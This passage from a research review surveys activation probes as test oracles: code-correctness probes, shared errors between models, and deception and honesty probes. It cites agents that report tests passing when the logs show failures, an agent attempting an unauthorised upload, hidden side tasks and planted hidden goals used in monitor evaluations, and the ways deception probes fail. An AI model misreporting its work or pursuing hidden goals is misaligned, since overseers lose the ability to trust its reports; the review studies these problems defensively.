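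The main tests of OPENIA and AUTOPROBE pool programs from many tasks, so they cannot rule out that the probes detect task difficulty rather than correctness. One result points towards this explanation. Bui and colleagues asked the models to rate the difficulty of each HumanEval task and found that OPENIA did well on easy and hard tasks but worse on medium ones. A probe that detects difficulty would show this pattern, because difficulty is least useful for predicting correctness on tasks that the model solves about half of the time.

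The tests on new programming languages have the same weakness. Both tools were trained on code in seven languages and tested on an eighth, with average F1 scores of about 0.75 for OPENIA and 0.80 for AUTOPROBE. But the HumanEval tasks were the same in every language, so the probes could have learned which tasks the model usually fails.

There is direct evidence that models represent something like difficulty. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) trained a probe on the activations of a small Qwen model at the last token of the prompt, before it had written any code. On 444 tasks from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, the probe predicted with an AUC of 88% whether the model's first attempt would pass. The AUC was still 84% after Di Cicco removed the effect of prompt length. Since there was no code yet to contain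 a mistake, the probe must have detected how likely the model was to succeed at the task.

### Comparing programs for the same task

*On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro and Devanbu, 2025) held difficulty fixed by comparing correct and incorrect programs for the same task. The researchers ran a model on both programs, recorded its activations at the last token of each, and subtracted one set of activations from the other. They repeated this for many pairs and used principal component analysis to find the direction in which the differences varied most. A new program's score is how far its activations point in that direction. They used a separate set of tasks to choose which layer's activations to use.

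In the tests, four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters had to pick the one correct program out of four, so guessing would succeed about a quarter of the time. Two alternatives to reading the activations were to pick the program the model considered most probable and to ask the model how confident it was in each program.

| Benchmark | Best alternative for each model | Direction fitted on the same benchmark | Direction fitted on MBPP+ |
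|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench (tasks that use software libraries) | 25–41% | 50–56% | 26–48% |
| HumanEval | 29–41% | 41–61% | 32–40% |

Directions fitted on the same benchmark clearly beat the alternatives, but directions fitted on MBPP+, an extended version of MBPP, lost most of that advantage.

Difficulty can't explain these results, but authorship might. The correct program was always the benchmark's reference solution, while the wrong ones were always written by language models. A direction that separates reference solutions from model-written code would pass this test without representing correctness. The reference solutions seem to have been distinguishable from the model-written code. On BigCodeBench, choosing the most probable program picked the reference only 5 to 6% of the time, far less often than random guessing would.

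In a second experiment, each model ranked ten programs that it had written itself, which removed this clue. On BigCodeBench, the program ranked first by the direction fitted on that benchmark passed the tests less often than a randomly chosen one for all four models (4.9% against 5.7% for Qwen). On HumanEval, the direction fitted on that benchmark did better than random choice for two models, the same for one and worse for the fourth. A direction fitted on a few artificial tasks beat random choice for three of the four models on both benchmarks, but the gains on BigCodeBench were only 1 to 2 percentage points.

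*On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, tested 576 combinations of model, data and method. No set-up was best everywhere. The best one on BigCodeBench averaged the activations over the whole program and picked the correct program 71 to 77% of the time. Fitting the direction on MBPP+ instead lowered its accuracy for Mistral from 74% to 36%.

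The researchers also paired reference solutions with mutants that contain a single seeded fault, so that both programs address the same task in nearly the same style. On BigCodeBench, a direction fitted on such pairs separated new pairs of the same kind with high accuracy, but it did not transfer to choosing among the four programs in the original test. The activations therefore contain some information about small faults, but a model may represent seeded faults differently from the mistakes that models make themselves. SEER had a similar gap between seeded faults and real bugs.

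In *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about diffusion language models, which write by repeatedly revising a partly masked text. Tests with small changes to the code suggested that their probes responded to more than style. However, the probes did not consistently outperform the models' own confidence.

### New languages and benchmarks, with the tasks kept apart

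Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, provide the best test of premise 2. They used two newer models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, and made sure that no problem used in training appeared in testing in another language. They compared a probe with a much simpler signal, the probability that the model answers "yes" when shown its own program and asked whether it is correct. The table gives the AUC for each method.

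| | Qwen3-Coder: probe | Qwen3-Coder: "yes" | gpt-oss: probe | gpt-oss: "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same language | 88% | 76% | 86% | 70% |
| New language | 79% | 76% | 69% | 69% |
| Trained on LiveCodeBench, tested on BigCodeBench | 66% | 65% | 58% | 65% |
| Trained on BigCodeBench, tested on LiveCodeBench | 70% | 82% | 69% | 72% |

The probe was far better than the probability of "yes" on programs like those it was trained on. In a new language, it was slightly better for one model, though the difference was not statistically significant, and no better for the other. On a new benchmark, the probability of "yes" did about as well as the probe or better. It also needs no labelled programs or access to activations.

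Campos and colleagues also calculated the AUC within problems, comparing right programs only with wrong programs for the same problem. In a new language, it was between 58 and 64% for every method and both models. Most of the probes' apparent success therefore came from detecting problems that the model tends to fail. For gpt-oss in a familiar language, the trained methods reached 69 to 78% within problems, so the activations carry some information about the particular program. This supports premise 1 but gives little support to premise 2, because most of the advantage disappeared in a new language.

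A probe might transfer better if it read only the part of the activations that the model uses. To find this part, the researchers copied pieces of the activations from the model's run on one program into its run on another, and looked for a small set of directions that transferred the model's "yes" or "no" answer. They then used these directions to predict whether the model's answer, rather than the program, was correct. For Qwen3-Coder in a new language, this raised the AUC to 73%, from 67% for an ordinary probe. There was no reliable gain for gpt-oss. In some of its layers, copying the directions controlled the answer more than 90% of the time, but the same directions were almost useless for predicting whether the answer was correct.

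### What the tests leave out

All these probes learn to predict whether a program passes a particular set of tests. Ribeiro and Devanbu count an average of about eight tests per task in HumanEval and about six in BigCodeBench. If a program passes them but fails on some other input, researchers still label it correct, both when training the probe and when scoring it. If a probe correctly rejected such a program, that would count as a false alarm. The published error rates therefore measure how often the probes disagree with the tests, and the true error rates could be higher or lower.

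The same caution applies to AUTOPROBE's results on security. Vu and colleagues labelled a program as secure if two automatic scanners, Bandit and CodeQL, found nothing wrong with it. AUTOPROBE's predictions matched the scanners' labels on 82 to 91% of programs, and o4-mini's on only 50 to 69%. This shows that a probe can learn to reproduce those labels, but not that o4-mini is worse at finding security flaws, since some of the mismatches may be the scanners' mistakes.

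### When to use a probe and when to run tests

A probe is most useful for deciding which programs to check first. OPENIA needs less than a millisecond per program once the model has written it, whereas running tests requires a suitable test suite and a working software environment. For this purpose, it may not matter that a probe mainly detects how difficult the task is. In the example with easy and hard tasks, a reviewer who checks only the programs for hard tasks reads half of the programs and finds 90% of the wrong ones. However, a single score doesn't show the reviewer where in the program to look. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) describes probes that read the activations for each line to locate the fault.

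Probes are less useful for choosing among several programs for the same task, because the task's difficulty can't distinguish between them. Bui and colleagues had OPENIA pick the best of several attempts. Within one benchmark, this raised the share of tasks solved by 4 to 6 percentage points, for example from 63% to 67% for DeepSeek Coder 6.7B. On a new benchmark, the gain was 1 to 2 points.

When a good test suite exists and is practical to run, running it is better than predicting its result. A failed test gives the developer an input that shows the fault, and the same suite works for code from any model, while a probe has to be fitted again for each model. Predicting whether code compiles is even less useful, because a compiler gives the exact answer in moments. AUTOPROBE predicted this with 96% accuracy for two of the models on HumanEval, but 96% of their programs compiled, so always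 predicting success would have been about as accurate. If there are no tests, asking a stronger model may work better than a probe for short, self-contained functions. For code that depends on the rest of a project, neither method was reliable enough in these studies to replace running the code.

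## Whether reading internals reduces errors shared between models

According to premise 3, an interpretability tool does not simply make the same errors as output-based checks. To test this, researchers need cases where the correct verdict is already known, so they can count how often two checks are wrong on the same case.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, November 2026) combines metamorphic testing, differential testing and probes in one experiment. The experiment uses opposite claims as a metamorphic relation and compares pairs of models, first by their outputs and then by probes on their activations.

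### The same claims, judged from outputs and activations

The study used 15 open-weight models from five families, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. The claims came from five datasets: short facts, answers to questions that invite popular misconceptions, passages with a yes-or-no question, pairs of texts where the second may follow from the first, and film reviews with a claim about their sentiment.

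The researchers got the output-based verdict on each claim by asking the model "Is this claim true?" and recording the probability it gave to "Yes". For the internal verdict, they added the answer "Yes" to one copy of the prompt and "No" to another, and trained two kinds of probe on the last layer's activations at the answer. One was the logistic probe described earlier. The other was a mass-mean probe, whose weights are the average activations for true claims minus the average for false claims.

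They then measured false agreement, the share of false claims that both models accept, or that both models' probes accept. Comparing the two cannot reveal these errors.

### Counting shared errors without an answer key

Measuring false agreement normally takes an answer key. The study introduces a lower limit, the consistency floor, that does not need one:

1. Pair each claim with its opposite, so that exactly one of the two is true. For example, one claim is that 61 is smaller than 72, and its opposite is that 61 is larger.
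2. Have both checks judge each claim separately.
3. Count the pairs in which both checks accept both claims, and divide by the total number of pairs.

In every pair counted, one claim is false and both checks accepted it, so the tester knows that the checks share an error without knowing which claim is false.

The paper gives an example with 100 pairs. Both checks accept the false claim in 10 of them, so false agreement is 10%. In 6 of those 10 pairs, both checks also accept the true claim, so the consistency floor is 6%. In the other 4, at least one check rejects the true claim. If both reject it, they agree, for example, that 61 is larger than 72 and not smaller. Their verdicts are consistent, so they look the same as agreement on the truth.

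Analyzing the same verdicts differently cannot raise the minimum rate of false agreement they establish. Suppose the two checks accept at least one claim in common in 95 of the 100 pairs, including 6 pairs where both checks accept both claims. Without an answer key, the one claim they both accept in each of the other 89 pairs could be true every time or false every time. False agreement could therefore be anywhere from 6% to 95%.

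### Why consistent probes hide their errors

For the models' own answers, the floor revealed between 71 and 98% of the false agreement, depending on the dataset. The share was this high partly because the models said "yes" too readily, which often led them to accept both claims. After the researchers raised the threshold for a "yes" until each model accepted as many claims as its probe did, the floor revealed 30 to 78%.

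Checking for contradictions revealed only 5 to 39% of the probes' shared errors on the three datasets with longer texts. The researchers had trained these probes on both claims of each pair, which always have opposite labels. A probe trained this way learns to give opposite verdicts, so when it gets a pair wrong, it tends to accept the false claim and reject the true one. On the passages with yes-or-no questions, both mass-mean probes made this swap in 73% of their shared errors, and only 5% of the shared errors were visible as contradictions. When the researchers trained the probes on just one claim from each pair, that share rose to 20%.

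Consistency is weaker evidence of correctness when a check has learned to be consistent. A low floor may mean that two probes share few errors or that their shared errors rarely involve contradictions.

### Fewer shared errors, but no more independence

The researchers had an answer key, so they could measure false agreement directly. Before the thresholds were adjusted, the two models jointly accepted 30.2% of the false claims. Most of that came from the bias towards "yes", so the comparison is fairer with the adjusted thresholds. The table splits false agreement into the two terms of the formula for shared error: the overlap expected by chance and the extra overlap due to correlation.

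| Share of false claims | Outputs | Mass-mean probes | Outputs | Logistic probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both accept the claim | 13.3% | 9.1% | 14.5% | 8.8% |
| Expected by chance | 9.3% | 5.4% | 10.5% | 4.6% |
| Added by correlation | 4.0% | 3.7% | 4.0% | 4.2% |

(The two output columns differ because the researchers matched each to a different kind of probe.)

Probes reduced false agreement by about a third, almost entirely because each probe was more accurate than its model's answer. The mean correlation between errors was 0.28 for mass-mean probes and 0.25 for the matching outputs, a difference that could be due to chance. Logistic probes had a clearly higher correlation than outputs, by 0.12. Part of that difference may be an artefact of training both probes in a pair on the same examples. Training them on separate examples lowered the correlation by 0.04 but did not change false agreement.

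Even the gain in accuracy may not be due to the activations alone, because the probes were trained on labelled claims while the models answered without any training for the task. The gain also varied by subject. On the questions that invite misconceptions, mass-mean probes cut false agreement from 21.0% to 10.2%. On short facts they made no clear difference, and on the passages they did slightly worse than the outputs.

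Choosing models from different families helped little. For mass-mean probes, the correlation between errors was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. For logistic probes, false agreement was slightly higher across families. It varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%. Choosing the pair with the least correlated errors could even make results worse, because such pairs often included an inaccurate probe. On short facts, the least correlated pair had a false agreement of 4.9%, compared with 0.6% for the best pair.

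### Finding the errors that two probes share

The researchers also trained a detector to pick out the false claims among those that both probes accepted. They measured its AUC, which reflects how well it ranked the false claims above the true ones. With mass-mean probes, the AUC was 82% on the kind of data used for training and 64% on a dataset left out of training. With logistic probes, it fell from 73% to 66%.

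On short facts, a reviewer who checked the tenth of accepted claims that the detector ranked most suspicious would find 78% of the shared errors if the detector had trained on similar facts, but only 38% if it had trained on the other four datasets. For some pairs of models, the detector's ranking on new data was worse than random.

A detector that read only the better of the two models did as well as one that read both, which suggests that shared errors don't leave a trace visible only in the two models' activations together. An ordinary logistic truth probe, trained to tell true claims from false ones, did better than either detector, with an AUC of 90% on familiar data. The detectors were mostly separating true claims from false ones too, but less accurately.

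A simpler score ranked claims by how close the less confident probe was to its threshold, and it needed no labels beyond those used to train the probes. Its AUC was 77% with logistic probes and 71% with mass-mean probes, higher than the AUCs of the detectors trained on other datasets when tested on the same cases.

### Truth probes on new kinds of claim

The detector did worse on new data, but the researchers had also retrained the truth probes without the new dataset, so either the detector or the probes may have transferred poorly. Truth probes have often done so. Poor transfer matters for shared error because the improvement over outputs came from the probes' accuracy and would disappear wherever they lose it.

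Truth probes seem to detect more than phrasing. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) rechecked published results and found that wording alone predicts truth barely better than chance on most datasets. But a probe can learn something narrower than truth. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple factual statements were almost perfect from the fourth layer on. On negated versions, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUC near zero, so they ranked nearly all the false statements above the true ones. A probe would do this if it responded to the association between Paris and France but not to the word "not". Probes on the middle layers handled negation well. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggests that success with negation depends more on the model than on the type of probe.

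Different tasks may also need different probes. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that most pairs of probes trained on different tasks had weights with a cosine similarity below 0.5, where 1 means that the weights point in the same direction and 0 means that they are unrelated. Only probes with similar weights worked on each other's tasks.

Probes generalize better when trained on varied data. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes on Llama 3.3 transferred well among five types of truth but failed in some other settings, while a single probe trained on all the datasets did well on each of them. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) cites similar evidence for joint training. But a tester without an oracle usually has no labels for a new kind of claim, and so cannot add it to the training data.

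### Whether a probe repeats its own model's mistakes

The correlation of 0.28 compares probes on two different models, so it does not show whether a probe makes the same mistakes as the output of the model it reads. Probes on two models could often be wrong together and still catch many errors in both models' answers.

That second question is central to an argument by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda. A common argument for interpretability is that a deceptive AI could say whatever people want to hear, but would find it much harder to fake its internal processing. Nanda (2025) replies in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* that this reasoning holds output-based methods to a stricter standard than interpretability, whose tools also make serious errors. Nanda expects neither approach to be highly reliable against systems far more intelligent than people, but thinks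 interpretability could still add a "de-correlated signal" to a set of imperfect safeguards.

The value of such a signal depends on how closely its errors correlate with those of the other safeguards. Nanda does not measure this correlation in his essay, but studies of factual and logical errors give some idea of it.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked models whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half of the conclusions were valid, and the others had one altered detail. The researchers tested each probe only on logical structures that were absent from its training. For a model with 4 billion parameters, the published accuracy figures imply these counts:

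| | Probe right | Probe wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model's answer right | 1,088 | 30 |
| Model's answer wrong | 52 | 30 |

In this experiment, the probe shared many of its model's mistakes but did not simply copy the model's output. Both were wrong on 30 conclusions, compared with about 4 if their errors had been independent, and the correlation between their errors was 0.39. As a test oracle, the probe would still have caught 52 of the model's 82 errors, with false alarms on 30 of the model's 1,118 correct answers.

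Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, offer a reason why some errors are shared. They distinguish false answers based on a misleading association from those with no basis in what the model has learned. Activations mainly reflected whether the model was recalling something, so those for the first kind of false answer largely overlapped with those for correct answers. Standard probes are therefore unlikely to detect the error when a model recalls Sydney as Australia's capital.

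In other cases, a model answers incorrectly even though the correct answer can be read from its activations. In one setting of *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe recovered the correct value in 74% of the cases where the model had given a wrong one, compared with about 2% for random guessing. *Cognitive Dissonance* (2023) attributed most disagreements between probes and outputs to different ways of arriving at a prediction, and few to deception.

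### What activations add to a good output-based check

An output-based check can use more than a model's answer. Many systems also report the probabilities of possible answers, and a tester can ask the same question several times.

In a study by Villuri and colleagues, the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, answered "yes" to all 1,200 questions, so its answers didn't distinguish valid conclusions from invalid ones. A probe on its activations had an AUC of 96%, but the difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no", which required no training, had an AUC of 89%. The score for "yes" was always higher, though usually by less when the conclusion was invalid. Changing the threshold for answering "yes" raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81%. For the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the probe's AUC was only about one percentage point higher than that of the score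 difference.

In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) compared probes with a stronger alternative, a classifier trained on the prompt, the answer's content and form, the model's probabilities and its consistency across repeated answers. They then added a probe's score and measured the change in AUC. They used cybersecurity questions and versions of Qwen and Llama with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

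| Task | Model | Output-based classifier | Probe alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Qwen | 82.2% | 82.9% | 85.0% |
| Multiple choice | Llama | 76.9% | 79.2% | 80.8% |
| Naming an identifier | Qwen | 98.9% | 94.4% | 99.1% |
| Naming an identifier | Llama | 97.1% | 91.5% | 97.5% |

On the multiple-choice questions, the probe alone was slightly better than the full output-based classifier, and adding the probe to that classifier raised the AUC by 3 to 4 points. In the other task, models had to give the catalogue number of a security weakness or attack technique, and an answer counted as wrong if the number did not exist. The probe added less than half a point on this task. The output-based classifier left little room for improvement, partly because the same numbers could appear in both training and testing.

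The advantage also varies between models. In *Inside-Out* (2025), a probe ranked possible answers to factual questions better than every output-based score, by an average of 57% for a Gemma model and 14% for a Llama model. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) predicted whether a model's second answer was correct using the model's stated confidence, its verdict on its own answer, its probabilities and an estimate of how reliably it could recall the subject. Adding a probe raised the AUC from 91.5% to 93.4%.

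A probe may be most useful when a model is confidently wrong. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana tested probes on the half of each dataset's claims about which a model was most confident. On the questions that invite misconceptions, 39% of these confident answers were wrong, and the probes' AUC was typically 18 to 30 points higher than the AUC of the model's own confidence. On the three datasets with longer texts, where confident answers were usually right, mass-mean probes typically had an advantage of only 1 to 5 points.

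For factual and logical errors, these results modestly support Nanda's argument. Activations add some information that good output-based checks lack, but much less than a probe's accuracy alone would suggest. Most of the models were small, and none of these studies tested the highly capable deceptive systems that Nanda is concerned about.

A probe also needs more than a low correlation with the output to show whether the answer is correct. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) inserted wrong intermediate results into arithmetic problems. Their probes detected the inserted errors with an AUC above 98%, but were close to chance at predicting which of these errors would lead to a wrong final answer.

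### Another model as the source of independence

Some of what a probe learns about a model may not be specific to that model. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict from a question alone whether a model would answer it correctly. Probes trained on a different model's activations usually did about as well as probes trained on the model's own, because the models tended to fail on the same questions.

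The researchers then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. A model's own activations now had a small but consistent advantage on factual questions, typically 1.5 to 3.4 percentage points of AUC on two of the three datasets, but no advantage in mathematics. A model's activations may show whether it can recall a fact, whereas the difficulty of a mathematics problem seems just as easy to detect using another model.

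If other models can supply much of the same information, a tester may not need to train a probe. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, had a second model read the first model's answer and measured how unlikely it found each token:

exp(−(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*_T) / *T*)

Here *T* is the number of tokens in the answer and *p*ₜ is the probability that the second model gives to token *t*. Suppose the question is when the United States entered the Second World War, and the first model's answer is the single token "1942". If the second model gives "1942" a probability of 2%, the answer scores 50. If it gives "1941" a probability of 80%, that answer scores 1.25. A high score is a warning that the answer may be wrong. The method requires no labels or training.

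On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, this score predicted errors with a mean AUC of 73%, compared with 60% for the first model's own uncertainty. It was especially good at catching confident errors that the second model did not share. When there was enough compute for the second model to write its own answer, comparing the two answers worked about as well on MMLU and much better on school mathematics, where the AUC was 90% instead of 62%.

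Gorbett and Jana found that models of similar size from different families could check each other well on MMLU. This is in some tension with the later finding that using different families barely reduces false agreement, though the two studies measured different things. A second model can expose many errors that the first model's uncertainty does not reveal, even if the two still share many mistakes. Cross-model checking failed when the two models had similar gaps in their knowledge. When Qwen checked Mistral on one set of trivia questions, the AUC was 42%, worse than chance, while Mistral's own uncertainty reached 85%.

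## Judging honesty, where the output does not settle the matter

A second model can often reveal a factual error without anyone reading activations. It helps much less with honesty, because it has no independent access to what the first model judged to be true. Suppose a coding agent reports that all tests passed when the log shows that one failed. The report is false, but the agent may have misread the log, or read it correctly and misreported the result. It could write the same report in either case.

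Comparing outputs cannot by itself show whether the first agent misread the log or knowingly misreported it. A second agent's report of the failure confirms only that the first report was false. If the first agent repeats its claim however the tester words the question, it may be sincerely mistaken or consistently dishonest. The difference matters to developers because presenting test results more clearly might fix a misreading, but not a tendency to misreport results that the agent has understood.

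*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 20,574 coding-agent sessions in which inaccurate self-reports made up 23% of the episodes of misaligned behaviour. Comparing an agent's report with a record of its actions reveals these inaccuracies, but not whether the agent lied or made a mistake.

### Honesty bugs

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents*, propose treating dishonest reports as a kind of software defect. An honesty bug occurs when a system whose task requires faithful communication makes an explicit claim that conflicts with its own judgement at the time of reporting. Let *F*(*x*) be 1 if the task and context *x* require faithful communication, and 0 if they do not. For a proposition *p*, let *S*(*j*ₚ, *p*) be 1 if the model judges *p* to be true and 0 if it judges *p* to be false. Let *S*(*y*, *p*)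 record in the same way whether the output *y* affirms or denies *p*. There is an honesty bug if *F*(*x*) = 1 and, for at least one proposition,

*S*(*j*ₚ, *p*) ≠ *S*(*y*, *p*)

In the paper's example, an agent must run a test suite and report whether all tests passed, so *F*(*x*) = 1. The log records a failed test. Immediately before reporting, the agent writes in its reasoning that one test failed and the suite did not pass, and it writes nothing later that revises this. It then reports that all tests passed. For the proposition "all tests passed", *S*(*j*ₚ, *p*) is 0 and *S*(*y*, *p*) is 1, so the oracle reports an honesty bug.

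Now suppose that the log and the report are the same as before, but the tester has no record of the agent's reasoning. The report is still false, but *S*(*j*ₚ, *p*) is unknown, so the only justified verdict on honesty is "inconclusive". The tester can't infer *S*(*j*ₚ, *p*) from the log, because it shows what happened to the tests but not how the agent understood it.

An honesty oracle checks a model's statements against what the model judges to be true, not against the facts. A model that invents a reference and takes it to be real makes a factual error but has no honesty bug. An agent that reports a pass when it thinks the test failed has an honesty bug, even if the test passed. An agent playing a werewolf in the party game Werewolf can claim to be a villager without having an honesty bug, because the game permits deception. The definition also leaves out omissions, implied claims and overstated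 confidence. Leaving these out makes verdicts clearer, but it means an agent can mislead people badly without having an honesty bug.

### Written reasoning and follow-up questions

Xiao and colleagues distinguish direct from indirect evidence of a model's judgement. Direct evidence is the reasoning that the model wrote during the run. Some commercial services provide only summaries or later explanations, which don't count. Even the original reasoning may not reflect the model's judgement, and it is evidence only if it does. In a case from the company Cohere that the paper cites, a Qwen model tried to upload something to an outside system although its reasoning described responding without tools. Reasoning can also omit the relevant judgement, so a report that doesn't conflict with the reasoning may still be dishonest.

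A complete record can still be hard to interpret. In *Trilemma* (2026), an agent acting for an employee reads a message in which she calls herself "substantially underprepared" for a task. In its reasoning, the agent first concedes that presenting her as strong at the task would contradict this, then concludes that doing so is "not a lie". The paper calls this motivated reasoning. An honesty oracle that counts only the agent's final judgement might have to accept the claim that she is strong at the task as honest.

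Indirect evidence comes mainly from follow-up questions, which a tester can put to any model. But the model answers after making the original claim, so its answer may reflect a revised judgement. A model that has lied may lie again, and an honest one may confess to something it did not do. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, put 160 questions to Llama 3.3 about four flaws it did not have, such as inventing citations. It falsely confessed 31 times. One newer Qwen model did so once and another did so four times.

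### What a probe would have to assume

Neither kind of evidence involves activations. A probe could help when both are inconclusive, since it needs no written reasoning and can read the model's state as it makes the claim. A tester could use one of the truth probes described earlier to check whether the model represents "all tests passed" as false while asserting it. Deception probes are more common, and they learn from labelled examples to predict directly whether a response is dishonest.

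Both approaches assume that the model represents its judgement in a form that a probe can read. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) treats a model as having a belief to the extent that attributing the belief to it helps to predict its behaviour. By this standard, a model could believe that a test failed without an easily readable internal representation of that belief.

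A deception probe also assumes that dishonest responses have something in common internally. Smith and colleagues illustrate how this assumption could fail with a chess program that often plays a particular kind of attack. An opponent can learn to expect the attack, but the program may have no internal representation of it, because a general search may produce each move separately. Whether deceptive responses in language models share a mechanism is an empirical question.

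### The instruction-pair probe

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) developed the deception probe that later studies most often use as a baseline. According to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), Goldowsky-Dill's team instructed a model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, then gave it a factual statement such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth". The statement was the same under both instructions, and the model did not choose it. The team recorded the activations at every token except the last five, so the recording usually stopped before the statement had become true or false. They then trained a logistic probe to predict from these activations which instruction the model had received.

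The probe therefore has to rely on the effect of the instruction, which the researchers hoped would resemble an intention to deceive. Its AUC was above 96% on quite different material, in tests where models concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed. It reportedly detected 96% of the lies in a role-playing set at a false-alarm rate of 1%, but Cooney and colleagues found an error in how the published code set the threshold. When they corrected it, the detection rate fell to 73%.

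The false-alarm rate also depends on which honest responses are used to test the probe. In Cooney and colleagues' version, the 1% applies to responses to everyday instructions. Natarajan and colleagues found that the probe flagged many harmless passages of fiction, and they cite Parrack and colleagues (2025) for similar false alarms on fiction and role-play. In one of their examples, a model was told to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation. When asked whether Boeing had known about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes, the model answered truthfully, and the probe flagged the answer as deceptive. The researchers suggest the probe may have reacted to the model's departure from its role.

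They then tried 57 pairs of instructions on Gemma 2 9B, including pairs about specific kinds of deception such as bluffing, evasion and concealment. They tested the resulting probes on ten datasets.

| Instruction pair used to train the probe | Mean AUC |
|---|---|
| The original "honest person" and "deceptive person" | 68.9% |
| The best single pair, chosen on separate examples | 72.1% |
| The best pair for each dataset, chosen after seeing the results | 79.7% |

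The original pair did worst on a dataset in which models deny known facts under pressure. Its AUC there was 37%, so it usually rated honest answers as more deceptive than dishonest ones. A pair about dishonesty under pressure raised the AUC to 70%. Across 2,000 probes, the choice of instructions explained 71% of the variation in performance, while the choice of factual statements explained less than 3%.

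Natarajan and colleagues conclude that developers should decide which kind of deception worries them and train a probe for it. Their best figure is somewhat optimistic because it depends on choosing the right pair with hindsight. When they created test sets for 16 known kinds of deception, the matching probe ranked in the top three in only half of the cases. Several of these kinds, such as evasion and concealment, may also involve no false claim, and therefore no honesty bug.

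### Following instructions or telling the truth

A probe trained on lies that a model was instructed to tell may learn to detect something about the instructions rather than the lying. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested this on Llama 3.3 and two Gemma models in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They had the models play 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther, and paired each character's answer with the ordinary assistant's answer to the same question.

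Most of the published probes had an AUC between 86% and 94% on Llama when each answer followed the prompt that had produced it. But a probe could achieve this by distinguishing the prompts, so the researchers placed both answers after the character's prompt. The AUC then fell from 86% to 44% for the instruction-pair probe, and from 90% to 33% for Cooney and colleagues' probe, which reads the model's answer to "did you lie?"

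A third test separated truth from obedience. The model had to solve a sum and put the answer in square brackets, and the probes compared a correct answer in round brackets with a wrong answer in square ones. The instruction-pair probe's AUC was 17%, so it usually rated the wrong but obedient answer as more honest. All but one of the published probes scored below 50%. The researchers then trained their own probe on data that included models instructed to give wrong answers, so that obedience no longer correlated with truth. It reached 98% when both answers came after the character's prompt and 100% on the brackets test. However, they had designed its training data with these tests in mind, and they expect other misleading associations to remain.

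The study also counts any statement that contradicts the ordinary assistant's beliefs as a lie, even in role-play, so a probe should flag the flat-earther. Natarajan and colleagues treat an alarm about harmless role-play as a mistake. Under the definition of an honesty bug, whether the alarm is a mistake depends on whether the situation required faithful communication. The same probe, given the same activations, can therefore have quite different error rates depending on the rule used to turn its output into a verdict.

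### Training on many kinds of falsehood

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) presents the most successful deception probes so far. Their training set contains 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. Half include a falsehood that contradicts something earlier in the transcript, such as an assistant misreporting the result of a tool it has just used. The text alone is enough to label each transcript, without investigating what the model believed. The largest of the four kinds of probe is a small transformer that reads activations from six layers at every token of the final exchange.

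The researchers tested the probes on agents that used Qwen3.5, Nemotron-3 and Kimi K3 models. In two simulated environments, SHADE-Arena and BashArena, the agents carried out ordinary tasks, and some also had instructions to complete a hidden side task. After each step, software added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No".

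The competing text monitors were language models that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning or system prompt. The probes' AUC was 98.7% in SHADE-Arena and 98.0% in BashArena, compared with 97.7% and 97.6% for the best text monitors. The difference was larger at a 1% false-alarm rate, where the best probe on the largest Qwen model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the side-task steps than a Kimi K3 monitor did, and cost much less to run.

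The researchers set that threshold on the test data, so the false alarm rate may be higher in new settings. The rate also applies to each step, so an honest agent that takes 40 steps has a 33% chance of triggering at least one false alarm, if false alarms are independent. The text monitors could not see the instruction to carry out the side task, while the probes probably read activations from a model that had seen it. A probe couldn't succeed just by detecting the instruction, because steps before the side task began counted as innocent. But if an agent sabotaged its work unprompted, its activations would contain no traces of such an instruction.

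In another test, closer to the problem of the false report, two models denied having the same hidden goal, which the researchers had planted in only one of them. The denials alone could not show which model was lying. A probe distinguished the false denials from the true ones with an AUC of 99.5%, catching 94% of the lies with 3% false alarms. This is strong evidence for premise 1, because the activations contained information missing from the text.

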